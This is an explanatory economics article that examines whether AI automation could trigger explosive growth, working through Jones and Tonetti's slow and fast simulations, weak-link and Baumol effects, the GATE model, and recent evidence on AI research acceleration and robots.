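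In Jones's example, computers do matrix calculations almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI that made those choices well would remove these weak links, but tasks such as running physical experiments would remain. The estimates of σ for capital and labour do not measure σ between research tasks, which may differ from its value in the rest of the economy.

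### Forecasts for ten years

Early forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differed widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. In *AI and Growth*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Both papers date from mid-2024, so they could not use evidence from later AI systems.

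Over ten years, the two estimates amount to gains of less than 1% and about 7%. Under the weak-link formula with σ at 0.3, a 1% gain requires infinite productivity at tasks that account for about 2% of costs, and a 7% gain requires infinite productivity at tasks that account for about 15%. Actual improvements are finite, so AI would have to affect somewhat more of the economy to produce these gains.

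If machines took over all cognitive work within ten years, the 19% gain in the 2026 calculation would add more than twice as much to annual growth as Aghion and Bunel estimated, even if none of the freed workers found anything else to do. But the calculation does not forecast when full automation of cognitive work will happen. Jones expects the effect on growth to stay modest for a decade or two because removing the weak links takes time, Conversable Economist reports.

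## How long do simulated economies stay close to the old path?

Even growth that is heading for infinity can start slowly. The simplest model of such growth has only one quantity, income, and a feedback loop that makes the growth rate depend on it:

growth rate = g₀·X^(Φ−1).

Here X is income (starting at 1), g₀ is the starting growth rate, and Φ is again the strength of the loop. If Φ is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If Φ is 2, it doubles every time income doubles.

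The reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, then falls by Φ−1 every year. With growth starting at 2%, the reciprocal starts at 50. If Φ is 2, it falls to 40 after ten years, which means growth of 2.5%, and reaches zero after 50 years, when growth becomes infinite. In general,

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (Φ−1)·g₀·t),

and income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ−1)·g₀) years. The table starts from 2% growth and compares income with a steady 2% trend.

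| Years from the start | Growth if Φ = 2 | Income if Φ = 2, relative to trend | Growth if Φ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 2% higher | 2.2% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 12% higher | 2.4% |
| 30 | 5% | 37% higher | 2.6% |
| 40 | 10% | 2.2 times | 2.9% |
| 45 | 20% | 4.1 times | 3.1% |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | 3.3% |

On any such path, growth stays below double its starting rate for the first half of the time. Each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. With Φ at 2, growth takes 25 years to go from 2% to 4%, about 12 more to reach 8%, and about six more to reach 16%.

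A weaker loop keeps growth ordinary for longer but delays the explosion. With Φ at 1.4, growth is still below 3% after 40 years, and income becomes infinite only after 125 years. With Φ at 2, income becomes infinite much sooner, but growth leaves its normal US range within about ten years.

The formula also gives past growth rates. If Φ had always been 2 and growth were 2% today, growth would have been 1% fifty years ago and 0.5% a hundred and fifty years ago. But US income per person grew by 1.76% a year between 1870 and 1929. A Φ of 1.1 fits the record better, implying growth of about 1.5% a hundred and fifty years ago, but it puts the explosion 500 years away. A strong loop could therefore fit the US record only if it became strong recently or if something else was holding growth down. Jones and Tonetti assume the first in their fast simulation and the second in their slow one.

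### The slow simulation in three versions

In the slow simulation, which starts in 2020, machines keep improving at the rate estimated for US private business since 1950. The table shows the baseline case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Income is relative to what it would be if growth continued at its starting rate. The figures come from Jones and Tonetti's papers of 15 January and 29 March 2026 and Jones's slides of 1 May 2026.

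| | 15 January | 29 March | 1 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | not stated |
| Φ | 1.40 | 0.95 | not stated |
| Growth at the start | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Growth in 2040 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Growth in 2060 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Growth in 2080 | 3.1% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Income in 2040 | 4% higher | 3% higher | 4% higher |
| Income in 2060 | 19% higher | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| Income in 2080 | 55% higher | 35% higher | 38% higher |

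A gain of 13% by 2060 amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. An economy that stayed on the 2% trend would reach the same income six years later.

Growth rates in the January and March economies differ by only a tenth of a percentage point in 2060, even though their long-run paths are very different. With Φ at 1.40, income becomes infinite at a finite date, while with Φ at 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19% a year. Forty years of data from such an economy would therefore be little help in predicting whether its growth would explode.

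The January version shows a larger income gain partly because its trend grows at only 1.4% a year, below the historical US rate of 2%. Compared with a 2% trend, the January simulation would show four decades of slightly disappointing growth, with income about 6% lower in 2060. Income moves ahead only later and is about 9% higher in 2080.

The March paper's introduction gives 2075 as the year growth reaches 2.5%, but the labels on its growth chart imply 2060. The earlier date fits the income figures better. If growth rose evenly and reached 2.5% only in 2075, income in 2060 would be about 7.5% above trend instead of 13%.

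In all three versions, growth stays close to the old path for 40 years, but no sharp rise follows soon afterwards. In the January version, growth doesn't reach 4.3%, about three times its starting rate, until 2100. The equations of the March version imply that growth doubles to 4% only in the 2130s. The slow simulation therefore describes more than a century of mild acceleration.

Slow adoption could add to this delay. Firms in the model switch a task to machines as soon as machines become cheaper, without delays for regulation, retraining or building the machines' reputation. Jones uses self-driving cars to show how gradual a transformation can be. More than 20 years have passed since the 2005 DARPA race for driverless vehicles. Part of that time went into making the cars good enough, which the model includes, and part into testing and permits, which it leaves out.

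The numbers have probably changed since March because of a new σ. Jones's February slides still showed the January results, so the first revision came between then and the end of March. In July, Bayesian Investor quoted a σ of 0.2, along with an automation rate of about 2% and growth of 13% by 2040 in the fast simulation. The 13% figure matches Jones's May slides, so those slides may already have used a σ of 0.2.

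A lower σ weakens the loop, while a higher automation rate strengthens it. If the other inputs stayed the same, the shortcut formula gives Φ = (0.5 + 2/0.8)/3 = 1.00, which could explain why the slow path hardly moved. All these figures predate the NBER working paper of November 2026, so they may have changed again.

### Three endings with the same beginning

Jones and Tonetti also ran the slow simulation for the two other long-run cases, one where machines eventually take over every task and one where people keep 3% of the tasks forever. Both paths are almost identical to the baseline for about 75 years.

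The three cases differ only in f̄, the constant that the model adds to machines' suitability for every task. It is about plus or minus one millionth in the two alternative cases. Such a small constant matters only for the very hardest tasks, because machines' suitability for the others is already much larger. The table compares f̄ with machines' suitability for the next task that firms would automate, using μ = 3.93, the value that reproduces the March results.

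| Automated share of tasks | Size of f̄ relative to suitability for the next task |
|---|---|
| 81% (2023) | 0.07% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 94% | 7% |
| 97% | 100% |

In the March version, the share of tasks done by machines reaches 90% in the 2060s and 94% around 2095. By then, machines' cost advantage over people is growing by about 7% a year, so a 7% difference in how well a task suits machines changes when they take it over by about one year. The different endings diverge only after about 2095.

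The 75-year figure therefore depends on the assumption that people permanently keep 3% of tasks, which Jones and Tonetti chose for illustration. If the share were 15%, the limit would already reduce machines' suitability for the next task by about two fifths, and automation would be slowing now. The simulations show that a small set of permanently human tasks can go unnoticed for a long time, but they provide no evidence that the set is small.

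Coey summarises the January version as suggesting that a growth explosion "might be detectable some time after 2100". That is about right for the final explosion, but the acceleration leading up to it would be obvious earlier, because by 2100 income in the January simulation is almost two and a half times its trend.

### The drag that fades

Part of the slow simulation's early acceleration occurs because the drag from "other" TFP growth fades. This drag starts at 0.6 percentage points a year in the March version and 1.5 in the January version.

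In the long-run feedback equation, the loop without a drag supports growth in income per person of Φ·(g+n), where g is the current growth rate and n is population growth. In the March version, that is 0.95 × 3%, or 2.85%. A drag of 0.6 points lowers growth by 0.6/(1−0.36), or about 0.94 points, once lower output has also reduced investment in machines. That leaves 1.9%, slightly less than the economy's starting rate of 2.0%, so growth would drift slowly downwards if the drag never faded.

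The table follows the March equations forward with the capital share held at 36%, under three assumptions about the drag.

| | 2020 | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag stays at 0.6 points | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Drag shrinks by 2% a year | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| No drag from the start | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Published simulation | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

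The second row nearly matches the published path, so the actual drag probably fades at about that speed. The first row shows no acceleration. At the starting values, the loop is only strong enough to offset the drag, and growth begins to accelerate because the drag shrinks. The loop still matters, because in the third row growth keeps rising by about a quarter of a point per decade after the drag has gone.

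The January version depends on this assumption even more. With Φ at 1.40, the loop would support growth of 1.40 × 2.4%, or about 3.4%, but a drag of 1.5 points lowers that by about 2.4 points. The remaining 1.0% is below the starting growth rate of 1.4%, so with a permanent drag, growth would have fallen even though Φ was well above 1. Growth would have had to start above roughly 2.4% for the loop to outweigh the drag.

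Whether the drag should fade depends on what it represents. Jones and Tonetti mention worsening misallocation as one possibility, meaning that capital and workers end up in less productive places. Misallocation cannot get worse forever, so a drag from this source should eventually stop. But if the drag partly reflects an overestimate of how much labour automation freed, that part was never real, so it cannot fade and raise future growth.

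The size of the drag also depends on a guess about how fast people improve. The historical data determine only the sum of people's improvement and the other sources, so other splits fit equally well. Jones and Tonetti write that they chose the 0.5% for people "via introspection". The table keeps the sum at −0.1% and the gap between machines and people at about 3.6 points.

| People's improvement per year | Other sources at the start | Φ | Long-run growth |
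|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.1% | 0.69 | 2.2% |
| 0.25% | −0.35% | 0.82 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% (March version) | −0.6% | 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.75% | −0.85% | 1.08 | explodes |

The simulated economy grows at about 2% more or less forever if people have not improved at all at the tasks they do without machines, but growth eventually explodes if they improve by 0.6% a year or more. A higher rate of improvement makes ideas more powerful, because the same stock of ideas must have produced both that improvement and a correspondingly faster improvement in machines. It also implies a larger drag on growth today, so the stronger feedback loop does not yet show in the growth rate.

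The historical evidence supports the slow acceleration less directly than it appears from the simulations. The data on private business since 1950 fit both a loop that accelerates growth and one that only sustains it.

### A boost to research

In the slow simulation, research is automated at the same pace as the rest of the economy. In their January version, Jones and Tonetti tested what would happen if AI also made research permanently 25% more productive from the start, a figure they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

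| | Growth without the boost | Growth with the boost | Income relative to trend with the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 22% higher |
| 2060 | 2.4% | 3.6% | 73% higher |
| 2080 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 3.1 times |
| 2100 | 4.3% | 7.3% | 7.7 times |

The boost brings the acceleration forward by almost three decades. Growth reaches 2.7% in 2040 instead of the late 2060s, and 3.6% in 2060 instead of the late 2080s.

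With a weaker loop, a single improvement in research productivity would raise growth only temporarily, because ideas would soon become harder to find. In the January version, the loop is strong enough for the gains to keep growing. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the Φ of 1.40 and the fading drag, and the long-run effect would probably be smaller in the same test with the March values.

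The boosted economy would also be easier to tell from an ordinary one. More productive research immediately raises the growth of ideas from 1% to 1.25% a year, which in the January equations adds about 0.7 points to income growth in the first year. That would raise income growth from 1.4% to only about 2.1%, which looks normal by American standards, but from 2% it would reach 2.7%, above the average for 1950 to 1973.

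### The fast simulation

In March, Jones and Tonetti added a second simulation in which all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. In his May slides, Jones calls this scenario "Moore's Law everywhere", after the rapid doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The table compares income in this scenario with a 2% trend.

| | 29 March | 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start (2020) | 4.2% | 4.7% |
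| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income in 2030 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Income in 2040 | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Income in 2050 | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

In the March version of the fast simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. The revision between March and May roughly tripled income in 2050 on the fast path, but raised income in 2060 by only about 2% on the slow one. On a strongly explosive path, a small change in the starting growth rate or in Φ shifts the date of the explosion by several years, which greatly changes income just before that date.

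In the fast simulation, growth more than doubles on the first day because every machine begins to improve faster at once. By 2026 the economy should already be growing by 5% to 6% a year, about twice the fastest average in the United States over a couple of decades. Neither simulation combines decades of ordinary growth, as in the slow one, with an explosion within a lifetime, as in the fast one.

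In the simulation, the fast economy takes nearly 40 years to explode, longer than the one-line formula predicts. With growth starting at 4.2% and Φ at 2.06, the formula gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. Jones and Tonetti call the formula a rough approximation and attribute the delay to weak links, which take four decades to disappear.

The formula overstates how quickly growth rises here because it lets growth respond to income immediately. In the full model, higher output first has to pay for research and new machines, and the stocks of ideas and capital take years to build up. Ideas initially grow by only 1% a year, the rate carried over from the earlier period of slower growth, although research spending is now rising by about 5% a year. The formula gives growth of 7.6% in 2030 and 38% in 2040, compared with 6.1% and 9.6% in the simulation.

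For the January version of the slow simulation, the formula is wrong in the opposite direction and underestimates growth. It gives 178 years until income becomes infinite and growth of only 2.5% in 2100, when growth in the simulated economy has already reached 4.3%. The formula has no fading drag, so it leaves out the extra growth that comes as the drag disappears. Its dates are useful as orders of magnitude but could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

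Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. For example, growth could stay ordinary for several decades while the economy follows the slow path, then rise sharply when it switches to the fast one, perhaps because robots become as easy to improve as computers. But the early years would not gradually build up to the break, and its timing would depend on the technology. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) imposes such a break and puts GDP growth at 15% by 2030 in its most extreme scenario.

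If the switch were gradual, growth could look ordinary for about a decade, but not for four decades. At the March values, giving all machines the computer industry's rate of improvement adds about 2.1 percentage points to growth before any feedback. Spread evenly over thirty years, the switch would add 0.7 points in the first ten years, raising growth from 2.0% to 2.7%.

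## What could make the acceleration come much sooner?

The slow simulation assumes that past trends in automation and research continue and that weak links limit growth throughout. If AI soon changes either trend or reduces the limits from weak links, growth could accelerate within years.

### Parameters that AI could change

Coey responds to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper by listing things a model of AI might need. He gives no estimates and admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. But the equations in the 29 March 2026 version show roughly how much most of his suggestions would matter.

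In those equations, a single stock of ideas makes machines better at every task in the same proportion. Coey expects firms to aim research at the weak links instead, because the rewards are largest there. With μ at 3.93, machines' cost advantage has to rise about fifteenfold to halve the tasks left to people. If targeting the weak links reduced the required rise to fourfold, the predicted automation rate would double, from 1.4% to 2.8% a year.

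But inventors have long had this incentive, because scarce tasks take a growing share of spending when σ is below 1. The measured automation rate for 1950 to 2023 already reflects any effort they directed at those tasks. Coey's argument works only if AI makes progress possible on tasks where earlier research failed.

He also doubts that the idea production function will stay the same. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. Moving φ from −2 to −1 lifts Φ from 0.95 to 1.43, enough for growth to explode eventually. But the early effect is tiny, because raising φ slows how quickly ideas get harder to find from now on and doesn't make today's research more productive. If research spending keeps growing by 3% a year, ideas grow by only about 1.1% a year after a decade, up from 1%. An early acceleration requires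 a jump in research productivity, like the 25% boost that Jones and Tonetti tested in January, and ideally several.

AI that improves AI, which Coey finds missing from the model, could supply such a series. But better AI raises output only through the tasks it can do, so rapid gains inside AI laboratories would still have to carry over to work in places like hospitals and building sites.

Coey's next suggestion is to add digital workers, meaning AI systems that do a job much as a person would. The output of task i becomes

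Yᵢ = M(i)·Kᵢ + H(i)·Lᵢ + N(i)·Dᵢ,

where the first two terms are the work of machines and people, Dᵢ is the number of digital workers on the task, and N(i) is how productive each one is. Investment can increase D quickly, while the number of people grows slowly. But machines in the original model have the same two properties. They can replace people completely within a task, and investment adds to them. Digital workers change the result only if they are good at the tasks people still do, so this is really a prediction of faster automation.

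AI could also make people better at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year. Raising that rate by one percentage point would add about 0.6 points to TFP growth in the first year, even if no more tasks were automated, because labour receives roughly 60% of income. There is limited evidence that past tools had this effect. The baseline estimate of people's improvement from 1950 to 2023 is about zero, though it may miss some of the help that people got from machines.

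### Workers that investment can multiply

The idea that labour could grow like capital has a longer history. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) starts from estimates of world output over the past 10,000 years. In these estimates, annual growth first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A simple curve fitted to them reaches infinite output by 2047.

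Davidson attributes the long acceleration in growth to a loop in which more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke from about 1880, when people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they grew richer, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, extra output could buy more AI systems, and the loop would start again.

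History is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any particular date. Economists dispute how reliable the early figures are, and growth since 1900 has not followed the curve. The argument also assumes AI that can replace people almost everywhere, which machines in the slow simulation cannot do for more than a century. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and considered stagnation highly plausible too.

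Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap such AI would have to be. In one of their models, technology stands still and output depends only on workers and capital, but investment can buy both. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people invest. To estimate the cost, they combined the price of computing with a rough figure for how much computation a human brain performs, and got $15,000. The condition then holds when s is at least 20%, which is an ordinary rate for a rich country and the one Jones and Tonetti assume.

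At the high end of the range of estimates of the brain's computing power, a digital worker needs ten times as much computing and costs $150,000, and the same equations give growth of only about 6% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling hardware prices to reduce that cost, since the price of a given amount of computing was halving about every two and a half years. Their calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

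### Fast growth while people still work

Full automation may not be necessary for a burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which a fraction f of tasks stays with people and machines do the rest almost for free. All the economy's other inputs then move to the tasks that remain, and output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

With f at 10% and σ at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. At a σ of 0.3, it rises 27-fold.

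Jones and Tonetti find that making 95% of the economy free would raise output less than fourfold. The gains here are much larger because they assume that the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. With f at 5% and σ at 0.3, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a factor of 72. This is Jones and Tonetti's weak-link gain of 3.6 multiplied by 20, the gain from moving all inputs to the last twentieth of the tasks. The factor of 20 requires accountants and drivers to become equally good nurses and electricians.

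Even a hundredfold gain produces explosive growth only if it comes quickly. A hundredfold gain over 18 years is growth of about 30% a year. At the past automation rate of 1.7% a year, reducing the tasks done by humans to a tenth would take about 135 years, and the same gain would be growth of only 3.4% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument. They have no good estimate of f, and machines would not be infinitely productive. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

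### GATE

*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a model of the world economy from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In the model, the pace of automation depends on computing power.

The central quantity in GATE is effective compute, the amount of calculation that computers perform, adjusted for better software. Studies cited in the technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), found that better software halves the calculation needed to reach a given level of performance every 9 to 16 months. Investment pays for more chips and for research into better chips and software. Some of the effective compute trains AI systems, and larger training runs let them do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs digital workers on those tasks, and their output pays for more investment.

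A single imaginary planner sets investment to give households the most consumption over time. Because the planner foresees that full automation will be extremely valuable, spending on computing starts long before the AI earns much. In the default simulation, AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) compare this with the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data centre project.

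In the default simulation, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible". Growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% once AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6 (Epoch AI writes it as ρ = −0.65). Potlogea and Ho report that much lower elasticities usually still give a large acceleration.

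They also tested three assumptions that could slow growth in the model: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI could ever automate, and displaced workers never find other tasks. With all three assumptions, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it passed 30% around full automation.

Speed explains most of the gap between GATE and the slow simulation. The table shows what the formula for effective labour gives when machines automate 30% of the tasks people do now, assuming that workers move to the remaining tasks and that machines are plentiful.

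| Time taken | Automation rate | Growth in effective labour if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11% a year | 19% a year | 35% a year |
| 10 years | 3.5% a year | 5% a year | 9% a year |
| 21 years | 1.7% a year | 2.5% a year | 4% a year |

Growth is about eight times as high in the first row as in the last, while doubling σ multiplies growth by 1.7 to 1.9. The low σ in Jones and Tonetti's model slows growth, but it would not hold growth to ordinary rates if machines took over tasks this quickly.

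Growth speeds up so quickly in GATE because computing earns an enormous return, but real investors invest less than such a return would justify, which is evidence against it. Even with the research and uncertainty changes, initial AI investment in the model is 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest that firms may be investing too little because they cannot capture all the benefits, or because they fear regulation and taxes. They admit that they cannot fully explain the gap between the model and actual investment, and that investors may see something the model leaves out.

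GATE leaves out robots. It assumes that an AI system without a body can perfectly substitute for human labour at every task, and that enough computing can automate any task. It also leaves out technical progress outside AI, but including that would make growth faster.

### What AI can already do in research

Evidence on AI's ability to do AI research has changed quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

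Most of these are software tasks whose answers a computer can check, which also makes it easier to train models on them. Models are weaker when success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post, covers tasks from the company's own researchers. It puts the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing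 the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. That is far above Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000, though one researcher may run many agents at once.

Whole research projects are harder for AI models than single tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. The test covered only one invention. Newer models did better, but they already knew the method. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) ran a broader test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

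AI can speed up research well before it can do a whole project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct study of this, based on internal data from the AI company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how firmly it supports these conclusions.

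A doubling of research output would be hard to reconcile with severe weak links in AI research. With σ at 0.3, it would require AI to do 80% of the work (measured by cost) for free if researchers stayed in their old tasks, or 38% if they moved to the remaining ones. A doubling would therefore mean that AI already does a large part of the work, that σ is higher in this field, or that something else contributed more than METR thinks.

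Another Davidson post, *Updates from METR report* (2026), discusses whether the loop can keep speeding up. It divides the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. The METR results greatly strengthened Davidson's belief in the first step, but only slightly strengthened it in the second. Researchers need computers for experiments, and a shortage of computing could still hold them back after a doubling.

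Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar point about coding. If coding takes half of a project's time and the other half doesn't get faster, even infinitely fast coding can at most double the project's speed. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. OpenAI also warned in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that overall progress would probably lag behind the growth in code and experiments because research has many potential bottlenecks.

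### From test results to the automation rate

Converting a time horizon into a share of tasks automated requires an assumption about how task lengths are distributed. There are about 17 doublings between a one-minute task and one that takes a working year. If office tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, would let AI do roughly another fifth of all office tasks each year. By comparison, the past automation rate for the whole economy is 1.7%.

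The true rate of switching must be lower, because a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs unless the work is cheap to check. Long tasks also differ from short ones in ways other than length, such as how clear the goal is. Supervision and mistakes add to what the AI costs a firm.

Even a much lower rate would matter. Suppose half of the tasks humans do today are cognitive, and firms automate 10% of the remaining cognitive tasks each year while still automating physical tasks at 1.7% a year.

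| Years from the start | Today's human tasks still done by people | Automation rate for all remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 42% | 2.9% |
| 30 | 32% | 2.2% |

With σ at 0.3 and machines plentiful, the extra automation adds about 5 percentage points a year to the growth of effective labour in the first decade, but only 1.3 in the third. By then machines already do most cognitive tasks, and physical work again limits growth. Output would rise more slowly than effective labour at first, because the economy needs time to build enough machines. The boost also depends on office workers moving into physical jobs. If they didn't, the total gain would be only the 19% from the weak-link formula.

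On current evidence, a burst of growth is possible within a decade or two, even if machines improve at physical work no faster than in the past. A lasting acceleration would require faster progress in physical work too, which might come from AI researchers designing better robots.

### Physical work and robots

Robots that could learn any manual job as well as a typical worker would remove this limit. Some forecasters expect them around 2030. They argue that AI systems once learned a single task but can now apply what they learn from one task to another, and that robot arms in laboratories now learn delicate tasks this way. In their view, robot software mainly needs more data and computing power, and the hardware needs ordinary engineering. If they are right, machines will soon be able to do even the jobs that Jones expects people to keep for decades. The forecast of 30% growth by 2040 depends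 mostly on this assumption.

The evidence on robots is thinner than the evidence on software. A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task, but not how often it fails in an unfamiliar house or what an hour of its work costs. None of the tests by METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI described above involves a robot. An AI system can attempt a coding problem thousands of times with a computer checking each answer, while a robot has to practise in real time or in a simulation that may not match the physical world. Moravec also observed that tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, which is another reason not to extend the software trend to manual work.

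The price of robots may be a smaller obstacle than their ability. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a cost of around $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot. If such a robot lasts five years and works 2,000 hours a year, it costs $10 an hour before interest, power and repairs. By the switching condition, it can replace a $30-an-hour worker once it is a third as productive. Robots for half the American labour force would cost about $8 trillion, while Erdil and Besiroglu put the country's whole capital stock at $70 trillion.

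Once robots can do every task, human labour no longer limits output, and σ matters much less. Output still depends on how evenly the machines improve. If they become 100 times as productive at 90% of tasks and don't improve at the other 10%, output per machine rises 17-fold when σ is 0.3 and 28-fold when it is 0.5. But the slow tasks no longer tie growth to the number of people, because factories can build more machines to do them.

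If robots could replace workers, growth would depend on how cheaply the economy could add them. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, with a fifth of output going into investment, the economy grows 30% a year if each digital worker costs $15,000. If each one also needs a $100,000 robot, growth falls to about 7%. If a robot working day and night could replace four people, growth would be about 15%. These rates ignore wear and tear, which would lower each by several percentage points, but they also ignore any improvement in the robots after they arrive, which would raise growth.

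## What could keep the acceleration from coming at all?

Even if machines become good at most work, growth could stay near 2%, or rise and then fall back. Some tasks may always need people, investment cannot create more land or time, and organisations may be slow to adopt the machines. Many of these obstacles would only delay an acceleration or end it at a higher level of income. An obstacle would have to be both large and permanent to keep growth at its ordinary rate.

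### The Baumol effect

GDP growth is an average of the growth in everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on it. When goods are poor substitutes for one another (σ below 1), those that improve slowly become relatively more expensive and take up a growing share of spending. This shift is called the Baumol effect, or cost disease, and it means that fast progress in one part of the economy adds less and less to GDP growth.

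Suppose people spend half their income on machine-made goods, whose output grows by 5.5% a year, and half on services from other people, whose output grows by 0.5%. Suppose also that no tasks switch from people to machines and that σ is 0.3.

| Year | Share of spending on machine-made goods | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 24% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 1% | 0.6% |

The machines improve as fast in year 40 as at the start, but by then their improvement adds little to growth because hardly any spending goes on what they make. Past growth avoided this decline because firms kept moving tasks to machines.

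Rising incomes can strengthen the effect. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a comment on a paper by Pascual Restrepo, that people spend a larger share of their income on health care, entertainment and education as they get richer. Humans still do much of the work in these services, so spending shifts towards slow-growing tasks even if prices don't change.

But work can become expensive without being essential. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, gives the example of baristas in Washington, who earned about $17 an hour when the average wage in India was $2 to $3. Baristas aren't strictly essential, since machines can already pour coffee. Cafés pay them that much because they could earn similar wages elsewhere in a productive economy, and because customers can afford it.

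### Which human tasks can hold growth back

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if its amount or price must grow without limit for output to do so. Work is supplementary if its amount and price can both stay bounded while output grows without limit. Restrepo's examples of possible bottlenecks include producing food, shelter and energy, maintaining infrastructure, making decisions and advancing science. The supplementary examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

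Growth can continue despite a bottleneck in this sense. On the two-task farm with σ = 2, output grows without limit as harvesting does, even if hauling never increases. Hauling still counts as a bottleneck because the value of an extra load hauled also rises without limit.

Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do all bottleneck work. If only people did a bottleneck task while the rest of the economy grew, its price would keep rising until it was worth using computers, however much computing the task took. People can keep doing supplementary work because its price never rises that far. The proof assumes that machines can do every task with a finite amount of computing, using robots for physical tasks. This assumption rules out the case that matters most here, a bottleneck task that machines cannot do at any cost.

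Some of the work that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades stays human only because of the limits of robots. For example, rewiring a renovated building may well be a bottleneck, since it is part of providing shelter, but few owners care whether a person or a robot does it. Builders could also avoid some of this work by putting up new buildings with factory-made wiring. This obstacle delays the acceleration for as long as robots remain clumsy.

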